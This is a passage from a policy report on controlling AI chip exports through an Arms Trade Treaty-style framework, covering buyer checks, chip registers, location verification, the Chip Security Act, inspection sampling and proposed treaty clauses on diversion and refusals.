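An exporter's first defence is to look closely at the buyer. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance on warning signs, along with the policy statement on AI training discussed under Article 6. Exporters should be suspicious of a buyer that has no history in the business, conceals its ownership or will not describe the intended use. They should also check that the data centre has enough power and cooling to run what it has ordered. The power check is particularly useful for chips because they need so much electricity. Ten thousand H100s can draw seven megawatts before cooling, so a data centre with a two-megawatt grid connection could not run most of them.

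Warning signs are much weaker evidence against an established company that starts to misbehave after delivery. They also burden honest new cloud companies, which all lack a history.

End-user certificates are the arms trade's standard document, in which the buyer or its government declares who will use the goods and for what, and usually promises not to re-export them. Wood thinks certificates and checks on their authenticity should play a central role, but warns that they cannot replace a full risk assessment. Countries have no agreed definition of "end user", and Conflict Armament Research found "deeply inconsistent" practices in a sample of certificates.

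The usual certificate for a commercial data centre would name the cloud company as the end user because it runs the machines, but its customers decide what the machines do. A certificate for chips would therefore have to list the large customers and oblige the company to update the list. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report by The Information that Nvidia already demands something similar from "neoclouds", newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips. They reportedly have to disclose their customers and how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates them any hardware. Nvidia has not published the requirement, and a supplier has commercial reasons to want such a list, so a government could not simply rely on it.

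### Registers and location checks

To track chips after delivery, the exporting state needs to be able to identify each one. A register would record each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. Governments already accept this idea for small arms, which manufacturers mark individually under a UN tracing instrument mentioned in the treaty's preamble. A register would let an inspector or customs officer match a chip to its export licence, but it wouldn't show whether the chip was still at its approved location.

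Software can help establish where chips are. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives one millisecond after the message was sent, the round trip was at most 200 kilometres, so the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area.

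A fast answer proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may come from a distant chip or a congested network. Failure to confirm a chip's location is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove diversion.

The method is also too coarse to identify a building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A timing error of a third of a millisecond would produce that much uncertainty. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always enough to tell Malaysia from Singapore, because some data centres in the two countries are less than 20 miles apart.

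Nvidia has such a tool, called Fleet Intelligence. It announced the software in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for American government audits. It gave no start date. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool combines data from the servers with the delay in their communications.

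Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. The new requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it would not cover an interior ministry that runs its own data centre. Nvidia also still visits customers' sites after delivery to check that the products are there.

The table compares how far each tool can reveal the three kinds of diversion.

| Tool | Relocation | Change of control | Unauthorised remote use |
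|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on the buyer | Some warning in advance | Some, if ownership is unclear | Little, unless the buyer names its customers |
| End-user certificate | Creates a promise to enforce | Creates a promise to enforce | Only if it covers customers |
| Serial-number register | Identifies chips that turn up elsewhere | Yes, if owners must report sales | No |
| Location software | Yes, to within about 20 miles | No | No |
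| Inspection of the site | Yes | Sometimes, from documents and staff | Only with access to customer records |

Location checks and hardware inspections can find nothing wrong even when an unauthorised customer is remotely using every chip in the building. For remote use, the exporting state has to rely on the customer checks and audits proposed in the previous section.

### The Chip Security Act

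The United States may soon make some of these tools compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a group of chip bills that includes the Act. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed, but Congress had not yet passed the measure.

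*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House in June, would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that somebody can reliably verify whether they have gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The mechanism could be periodic inspections, regular statements from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for, or location checks by signal. The Department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and end user, but would not have to. The final text may differ from this version.

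The June text addresses the relocation of chips much more than their remote use. The Department would have to study mechanisms that reveal whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip. But the binding requirement mentions only diversion to certain destinations, so an unauthorised customer in a permitted country would not trigger it.

The text does not oblige the Department to require a kill switch, hardware changes for location checks, or anything that seriously weakens a chip's cybersecurity, but it does not prohibit them either. This partly answers the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which warns that a flaw in the mechanism could reveal the location of chips in sensitive American systems or even let an attacker disable them. Some risk remains because any software that reports on a chip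 gives attackers something new to examine, but the risk is far smaller for a program that answers a signal than for one that can switch the chip off.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives responding to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Its announcement three weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe, because a company would be unlikely to impose a tool on its customers if it thought the tool could not work.

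Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill is too weak. The deadline for the first requirement has grown from 180 days in the May 2025 version to a year, and stricter mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passes. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. The March text that Rehman quotes required the final rule to include a duty to report chips whose location a mechanism could not confirm, but under Huizenga's June text the rule only "may include" one. Without that duty, an operator could know for months that chips were missing before the government found out.

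### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector doesn't need to examine all 10,000 chips in the example order. Suppose 2% of them, or 200, are missing. If the inspector picks one serial number at random from the register, the chance that the chip is present is 98%. The chance that the first two are both present is 0.98 × 0.98, and so on. After *n* checks, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

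**1 − 0.98ⁿ**

For 149 checks, this comes to 95%. If only 0.5% of the chips are missing, the inspector needs 598 checks to reach the same 95%. The inspector can manage with slightly fewer, since nobody would check the same chip twice.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, 149 checks would again reveal a 2% loss with 95% probability. But a 2% loss there would be 2,000 chips, enough to train a substantial model. To detect a loss of 200 chips with the same probability, the inspector would need about 1,500 checks.

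If all 149 sampled chips are present, a loss of 2% or more is unlikely, because a loss that large would produce a sample with none missing only one time in 20. Some chips could still be missing, and the inspector would probably not notice a loss of ten.

Two complications weaken the result. Chips normally leave in whole servers, because the H100s used in data centres plug into a board that holds eight of them. If 200 chips are missing, they are probably 25 complete servers. An inspector might try to save time by opening 19 servers and reading all eight serial numbers in each. The chips in one server are either all there or all gone, so seven of the eight readings add nothing, and the 152 checks have only about a 32% chance of finding a gap. To get back to 95%, the inspector has to check one chip in each of about 140 of the 1,250 servers.

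Someone may also conceal that chips are missing. If a check on a missing chip reveals its absence only half the time, a 2% loss looks like a 1% loss. The same 149 checks then have a 78% chance of detecting the loss.

| Share missing | Chips missing | Checks needed for 95% | Checks needed if half the absences are concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 598 | 1,197 |

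No sample is large enough if the operator can conceal every missing chip, so the quality of each check matters more than the number of checks. Inspectors should choose the serial numbers themselves after arriving on site, and should read each chip's identity from the chip itself instead of from a label or a list. Location software makes this easier because it can query all 10,000 chips every day. Inspectors can then use their sample to test whether the software's answers are true.

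A gap also needs an explanation before anyone treats it as diversion. At the fault rate Meta reported, this data centre would have about 900 faults in chips or their memory a year. Some of those chips will be away for repair on any given day, and the repair records should show which ones.

### A proposed clause on diversion

The following wording is a proposal, and no treaty in force contains it:

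> (1) "Diversion" means that AI chips, without the exporting party's consent, (a) leave the facility named in the authorisation, (b) come under the control of a person the authorisation does not name, or (c) serve a customer that the authorisation excludes or that the operator has failed to identify as the authorisation requires.
>
> (2) Every party involved in a transfer, including importing and transit parties, shall take measures to prevent diversion. The exporting party shall assess the risk before it authorises an export, and refuse if specific evidence indicates that diversion is more likely than not despite the available measures.
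>
> (3) For an authorisation above 50 million TPP, the exporting party shall register the serial number, owner and location of every chip. The operator shall confirm every chip's location once a month, by a method that cannot disable the chip, and report within seven days any chip it cannot account for.
>
> (4) The importing party shall admit inspectors to any facility covered by paragraph (3) at least once a year, at no more than 24 hours' notice. The inspectors shall check enough chips, chosen at random and each in a different server, to have a 95% chance of finding a gap if chips with a combined TPP of three million are missing.
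>
> (5) A party that detects a diversion shall inform the exporting party and other affected parties within 14 days, and investigate the diversion.

Paragraph 2 adds a threshold for refusal, which Article 11 lacks. That threshold, "more likely than not", was too lax for catastrophic harms in the section on overriding risk, but it is defensible here because inspections and staged deliveries give the exporter a chance to discover a mistake. Paragraph 4 measures the loss by computing power, so inspectors have to check more chips at a larger site. If the official approves a first stage of 7,500 chips, as in the previous section, a sample of about 120 is enough. Paragraph 5 turns part of what Article 11 only suggests into a duty with a deadline.

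The clause places a heavy burden on importing states. Many governments would dislike having foreign inspectors in a building that handles their hospitals' data, and privacy laws may forbid operators to send some information abroad. To detect relocated chips, inspectors need serial numbers and locations, which reveal little about any patient. To detect unauthorised remote use, they also need customer records, and the objection to sharing those is stronger. An auditor from a neutral country could examine the records on site and report only the names of unauthorised customers.

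Even so, a duty of this kind suits chips better than Article 7 does. To assess the developer's part of the example order under Article 7, the official had to guess whether the developer would train a dangerous model, whether a hostile user would get hold of it, and what that user would do with it. Under Article 11, the official has to find out where the chips are and who is using them, which are present facts that different people can check and agree on. The assessment before export still involves a forecast, but officials can learn from past seizures and prosecutions for smuggling, and they have no such record for models that have not been trained yet.

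This advantage is greatest for relocation. A change of control usually leaves traces in company registers. Remote use is harder to trace because a customer may hide behind another company, and the cloud company holds most of the evidence. The task is still to identify a customer, which banks do routinely, though imperfectly, when they open accounts.

But preventing diversion cannot replace the assessment of harm, because diversion means only that a user lacks permission. A hospital that lends chips to another hospital without asking the exporting state has diverted them, even if nobody is harmed. The interior ministry could keep all 10,000 chips in the approved building and use them to identify people for detention without diverting any, and an inspector checking serial numbers would find every chip in place.

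## Who applies the tests and who checks them

Each party to the Arms Trade Treaty assesses its own exports through its own licensing office. The treaty has no inspectorate, and no court or committee rules on whether a party has complied. If a chip treaty copied these institutions unchanged, an exporting state could license 10,000 chips for a foreign interior ministry's detention system, and no outside body could overrule the decision or demand to see the file.

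### Why governments kept the decisions for themselves

Article 18 of *The Arms Trade Treaty* creates a small secretariat, which distributes reports, keeps a list of contacts, matches requests for help with offers, and organises meetings. The parties meet yearly to review how the treaty is working and discuss what its terms mean. Their rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but they normally decide by consensus, so a state under criticism can usually block a finding against itself. Article 19 leaves disputes to negotiation, or to arbitration or a court if both sides agree. Vestner notes that a state that breaches the treaty is also responsible under general international law, and that a state harmed by the breach can demand reparation. But the injured state would still need a court with jurisdiction over both states.

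Conflicting interpretations can therefore coexist indefinitely, since nobody has the authority to decide between them. For example, New Zealand holds that a "substantial" risk is "overriding", while Switzerland and Liechtenstein have declared that the harm must be more likely than not to occur.

Beijer reports that few governments, whether importers or exporters, wanted an international authority to decide individual cases. Many importers feared that outsiders would question their choice of weapons. Other importers hoped that a strong treaty would give them a right to buy, and exporters with strict policies worried that they might then have to reverse their refusals. Exporters would have the same worry about chips, because a country that could not buy them would be among the first to bring a case before any new tribunal.

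### Records and annual reports

A party does not have to show anyone the export records it keeps under Article 12. Under Article 13, a new party has a year to report on its laws and control list. After that, it must report by 31 May each year on the previous year's authorised or actual exports and imports. Annual reports may leave out "commercially sensitive or national security information".

A party does not have to report the sales it refused or its reasons for approving the others. Even a complete annual report might therefore show that a state sold 5,000 rifles to another country but not whether its officials looked into how the buyer's police treat prisoners.

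The exception for sensitive information would cause more trouble with chips than with arms. Competitors could infer from an order for 10,000 chips how fast a cloud company plans to grow, so almost every company could call its orders commercially sensitive. A chip treaty would have to list what states may withhold, such as prices and the names of buyers, and require them to publish the rest.

### How the parties have performed

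Twenty-five states had signed the treaty but not ratified it when the parties met in August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). Together with the 118 parties, they make up a large majority of the world's states, but some of the biggest exporters are in neither group. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) lists the 25 largest suppliers of major arms, a category that excludes rifles. Six of them are not parties: the United States, Russia, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine and Iran. They accounted for about 56% of exports in 2021–25, and the United States alone for 42%. In 2016–20, by Beijer's count, eight of the top 25 were outside the treaty and supplied 62%. None of those eight has joined since. The non-parties' share fell mainly because Russia's exports dropped by 64%.

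Many of the parties cannot yet apply the treaty fully. Wilton Park's *Effective implementation of the ATT* (2026), which came out of a conference at a British government venue, found that just over half have no national control system. These parties may still have some rules. El Salvador, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo told the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation that older laws on firearms, explosives and terrorism still give them a legal basis for some controls. But a firearms law does not set out how to assess a sale under Article 7.

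Reporting is also incomplete. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, a presentation for the secretariat, counted 70 of the 115 annual reports due for 2025, or 61%, compared with 72% at the same stage for 2015, the first reporting year. States kept 30% of the 2025 reports private, up from 8% in the first year, so the public can read reports from only about 43% of the states that owed one. Many of those reports contain little detail. Control Arms, in *Agenda Item 6* (2026), a statement to the August conference, judged that only 23% of parties had filed a report for 2024 with enough detail to be meaningfully transparent.

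The decline is partly due to new members. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting (2026) calculated that the rate for 2024 was 83% among the 61 states that owed a report for 2015. Newer parties often lack the staff or systems to collect the figures. Wilton Park's *Transparency and reporting and use of information* adds that some governments worry about national security or political embarrassment. Training can help with the lack of staff or systems but not with these worries.

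For years, the parties rarely discussed actual arms sales at their meetings. Before 2024, delegations questioned particular transfers only in 2017 (Venezuela), 2020 (Yemen) and 2022 (Gaza, the West Bank and Ukraine), and the conference took no decision on any of them. *Scaling up the effectiveness of the ATT's Conference of States Parties*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, complains that it had become "taboo" to mention the disasters to which exports were contributing.

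The war in Gaza changed this somewhat. In February 2024, at the request of Palestine and Control Arms, a working group held a special session on arms transfers in that conflict, and participants described specific sales and policies. But a participant writing for the Stimson Center recalls that when a Palestinian delegate raised the use of exported arms against civilians in Gaza at a preparatory meeting for the 2024 conference, the chair reminded delegates to "stick to the agenda topics", although the topic was how well Articles 6 and 7 were working. The parties later discussed how rulings of the International Court of Justice should affect export decisions, but took no further action. The final report of the August 2026 conference contains no finding on any state's compliance.

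There is little evidence on whether the treaty has changed what states export. Vestner surveyed the 58 initial reports that were public in March 2019 and found that only nine states had changed their rules after joining or planned to. Most of the changes were in states that previously had no specific law or authority for arms transfers. European exporting states generally concluded that they already complied. The survey covered laws and procedures, not individual sales, so it cannot show whether the treaty stopped any sales.

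Comparing members with non-members would not settle the question either, because states that ratified the treaty already tended to have better human rights records. The total volume of trade, which rose by 9.2% between 2016–20 and 2021–25, would not settle it because the treaty does not try to reduce that volume. The best-supported benefit is that some importing and transit states now regulate transfers they used to ignore. Such regulation would be useful for chips, which smugglers often move through third countries.

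### Who makes the chips and who has joined

Several of the states that matter most for AI chips are not parties to *The Arms Trade Treaty*, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

| State | Main role in AI chips | Position under the Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia and most other leading designers | Signed in 2013, announced in 2019 that it would not join |
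| Taiwan | TSMC, which manufactures most of the advanced chips | Not a party |
| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | Party since 2014 |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and chemicals | Party since 2014 |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Party since 2017 |
| China | A large buyer, with its own designers and factories | Party since 2020 |
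| Malaysia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Data centres and trade routes | Signed but not ratified |

Only 23% of Asian states are parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, according to the ATT Working Group on Treaty Universalization's *Co-Chairs' Report to CSP12* (2026). Of the five countries that the American rule of November 2026 singles out for their risk of diversion, only Brazil is a party. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have signed it, and Indonesia has not.

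A chip treaty could have quite different members from the Arms Trade Treaty. President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the Arms Trade Treaty at a National Rifle Association meeting, and chips do not raise the issue of gun rights. But a chip treaty would give other governments a say in a policy that Washington now sets alone. China's membership in the Arms Trade Treaty suggests that a great power can accept a duty to assess exports as long as it judges its own exports itself.

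Taiwan also faces a legal obstacle to joining the Arms Trade Treaty. The treaty is open to "all States", and the UN Secretary-General, who receives the documents of states that join, follows the General Assembly's practice on who counts as a state. In 1971 the Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative. Palestine overcame a similar obstacle when the Assembly voted in 2012 to make it a non-member observer state, and it joined the treaty in 2017 over Israel's objection. Taiwan is unlikely to win such a vote, because most governments recognise Beijing and do not treat Taiwan as a state.

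A chip treaty could avoid the question of Taiwan's statehood by copying the World Trade Organization, which admits "separate customs territories" as well as states. Taiwan joined it on that basis in January 2002, a few weeks after China. Beijing would have to accept the same arrangement for chips, where it has much more at stake. Taiwan could instead promise to follow the treaty without joining, but the parties would then have no obligations to it.

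America's absence from the treaty would do more damage than Taiwan's, because the United States already claims control over many chips that Taiwanese factories make to American designs or with American technology. If the United States joined, it would have to assess most exports of advanced chips, wherever they were made. If neither country joined, the duty would apply to few of these chips.

Such a treaty could still bind the countries where the data centres are. In the example order, the cloud company's chips would arrive without any assessment under the treaty. But under the definition of transfer proposed earlier, the cloud company's government would have to assess the AI developer's rental and prevent diversion. Its cloud companies might lose customers to companies in a neighbouring country outside the treaty.

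The treaty's export tests would not apply to the interior ministry's chips, because the ministry would buy them from a non-party and use them at home. The only government with a duty to prevent misuse would be the one running the detentions. So a treaty without the main producers could deal with some risky rentals and some smuggling, but not with direct sales to an abusive state.

### Equal treatment and country lists

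Article 5(1) of *The Arms Trade Treaty* requires parties to apply the whole treaty in a "consistent, objective and non-discriminatory manner", and Article 7(1) repeats "objective" and "non-discriminatory" for export assessments. The treaty does not define these words. In their ordinary sense, an assessment is objective if it rests on evidence that another official could check, and non-discriminatory if the state applies the same criteria to every buyer, though the answers may differ if the risks do.

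Chip controls often divide buyers by country instead. The American scheme of January 2025 left 18 close partners largely free of its limits and capped sales to most others. The current rules depend heavily on where a customer is headquartered.

Some country lists would pass the treaty's test. If the UN Security Council has imposed an embargo that covers the goods, Article 6(1) already forbids the sale. A list based on seizures, prosecutions and missing shipments is also defensible if the exporting state holds every country to the same standard. A list meant only to hold back a rival would fail, because it could block an order from a Chinese children's hospital while allowing an identical one from a hospital in an allied country.

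A government could reply that the Chinese authorities can requisition a hospital's computers for the army. Article 7 allows this argument because it concerns risk, but the government would need evidence that requisition was a real prospect, and would have to apply the same reasoning to any ally with similar powers.

Officials can use the list to decide which orders need closer study and still judge each one on its facts. An automatic refusal ignores the buyer's evidence and also the importing state's information, which Article 7(1) requires officials to consider. Automatic approval conflicts with the treaty too, because Article 7 requires an assessment before every authorisation.

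Supporters of lists can argue that they reduce the workload. Suppose a licensing office receives 2,000 chip orders a year and a full assessment takes 40 hours. Assessing every order in full would take 80,000 hours, or 50 officials working 1,600 hours each, and many states could not find 50 people with the right training. If a list sends only a fifth of the orders to full assessment and the rest take two hours each, the office needs 12 officials. A company can also check a list before it signs a contract, whereas it may wait months for an individual decision. And a published list leaves less room for favouritism than case-by-case decisions by officials, whom ministers or large companies can lobby.

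The case for judging each order is that knowing a customer's country reveals little about the customer. Smugglers set up companies in countries that are not on the restricted list, and a cloud company in an approved country can rent its chips to almost anyone. Restricting a whole country also penalises its honest buyers for what others did. Lists are hard to correct too, because removing a country may look like a political favour and adding one may start a trade dispute.

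For chips, a country list is best used to decide how closely to check an order. A buyer in a country with many smuggling cases might have to name its customers and accept an inspection before delivery, while a buyer elsewhere would have to do so only for a large order. Either buyer could still be approved or refused on its own record.

### Four ways to narrow a government's discretion

*Published reasons* would let parliaments, journalists and buyers criticise a decision. Some governments already publish part of this information. Norway and France report refused arms exports to their parliaments every year, and in Norway a committee holds public hearings before the full parliament debates the report. The Council of the EU's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) on arms exports contains data on the licences member states granted and denied in 2024.

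Publishing totals takes little more than staff time. Explaining individual decisions is riskier, because an explanation can expose an intelligence source, offend a friendly government or reveal a company's plans. A short summary, published some months later without the buyer's name, would avoid most of these risks. European governments would probably accept it. The United States would find it harder, since American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, and China is unlikely to explain its security decisions in public.

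*Notice of refusals* deals with undercutting. At $30,000 a chip, the example order is worth $300 million. If one state refuses it and another fills it, the first loses the sale without making anyone safer. EU states consult each other about refusals for this reason, but the Arms Trade Treaty does not require it. Article 7(6) only provides for sharing information about authorisations with importing and transit states on request.

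A competitor can also use a refusal notice to find a customer with money to spend. The treaty should therefore require a state that receives a similar order to consult the state that refused the first one, and to explain its decision if it approves the sale. A shared database would be cheap but not enough on its own. The secretariat's website already has a restricted platform for exchanging information, but no government has ever used it for that purpose. The forum for diversion cases works better, but it does not cover refusals in general.

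This is probably the easiest of the four additions to agree on. A government that refuses a sale gains when others do the same, and few states export advanced chips, so there would be few governments to consult. EU members already consult one another about refusals. Japan, South Korea and the United States exchange some refusal notices through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its members may still make a sale that another has refused. China is not a member and might not want to tell the United States which buyers it distrusts.

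*Outside review* would test whether officials do what their rules require. Independent experts could draw a random sample of past decisions, read the files in the exporting country and report on the quality of the evidence. They would not need the power to reverse a licence. Wilton Park warns that scrutinising individual decisions could discourage states from taking part, especially those still building their control systems. It suggests anonymous case studies and exercises instead. That advice makes sense for a new party with two licensing officials, but much less sense for a state that exports billions of dollars' worth of chips.

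Funding would also be a problem. The August 2026 conference warned that unpaid contributions put even its future meetings at risk, so a chip treaty should not rely on members' dues to pay reviewers. A fee of 0.1% on large orders would raise $300,000 from the example order, enough to pay several reviewers for a year. Small states that cannot investigate exporters themselves have the most to gain from such reviews. The United States and China would be the most reluctant to accept them, because reviewers would want to see secret files.

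*Standing in court* means the right to bring a case. In many countries a company can challenge the refusal of its licence, but the people whom an export might harm cannot challenge an approval. This gives officials more reason to fear refusing a licence than approving one. Letting human rights organisations challenge approvals would reduce this imbalance. The British and Dutch cases on F-35 parts showed that the outcome of such challenges depends on whether the treaty is part of national law and how far judges defer to ministers.

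Litigation is slow compared with how quickly chips become outdated. The Dutch case took almost two years to reach a final judgment, and a developer could train several models in that time. Courts must also protect secret evidence, and lenders may hesitate to finance a data centre whose licence is being challenged. The Netherlands already allows such cases, but American law exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, and Congress would have to change that. Requiring every party to allow these challenges could keep the largest exporter out of a chip treaty, so the treaty should let national law decide who may sue.

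### Wording for equal treatment and refusals

The following clauses are a proposal and are not in force anywhere:

> (1) A party shall apply the same criteria and standard of evidence to every buyer. It may use a buyer's country to decide how closely to examine an order, based on published evidence of diversion or misuse, which it shall review every two years. It shall not approve or refuse an order solely because of the buyer's country, unless Article 6 requires refusal.
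>
> (2) A party that refuses all or part of an order above 50 million TPP shall notify the other parties within 14 days, naming the end user that caused the refusal and giving the main reason. For three years, a party that receives an order involving the same end user shall consult the refusing party before deciding. If it approves the order, it shall explain why to all parties.
>
> (3) Each party shall publish every year the number, total TPP and destination of the exports it approved and refused, with a summary of its reasons. It may withhold buyers' names, prices and intelligence sources.
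>
> (4) Every three years, independent experts shall examine a random sample of each party's decisions and publish their findings without naming buyers.

The exception in paragraph 1 preserves the UN embargoes and any AI treaty that bars supplies to states without agreed safeguards. Paragraph 2 names the end user because a refused customer can easily change suppliers. In the example order, the official refused the export of 2,500 chips because of the developer. If the developer then asked a cloud company in another country to buy chips for it, that company's supplier would apply for a licence, and the licensing office would find the earlier refusal. The office could still approve the sale if it had better evidence or stronger safeguards. If the exporting state was not a party, it would not receive notice of the refusal and could allow the sale without consulting anyone.
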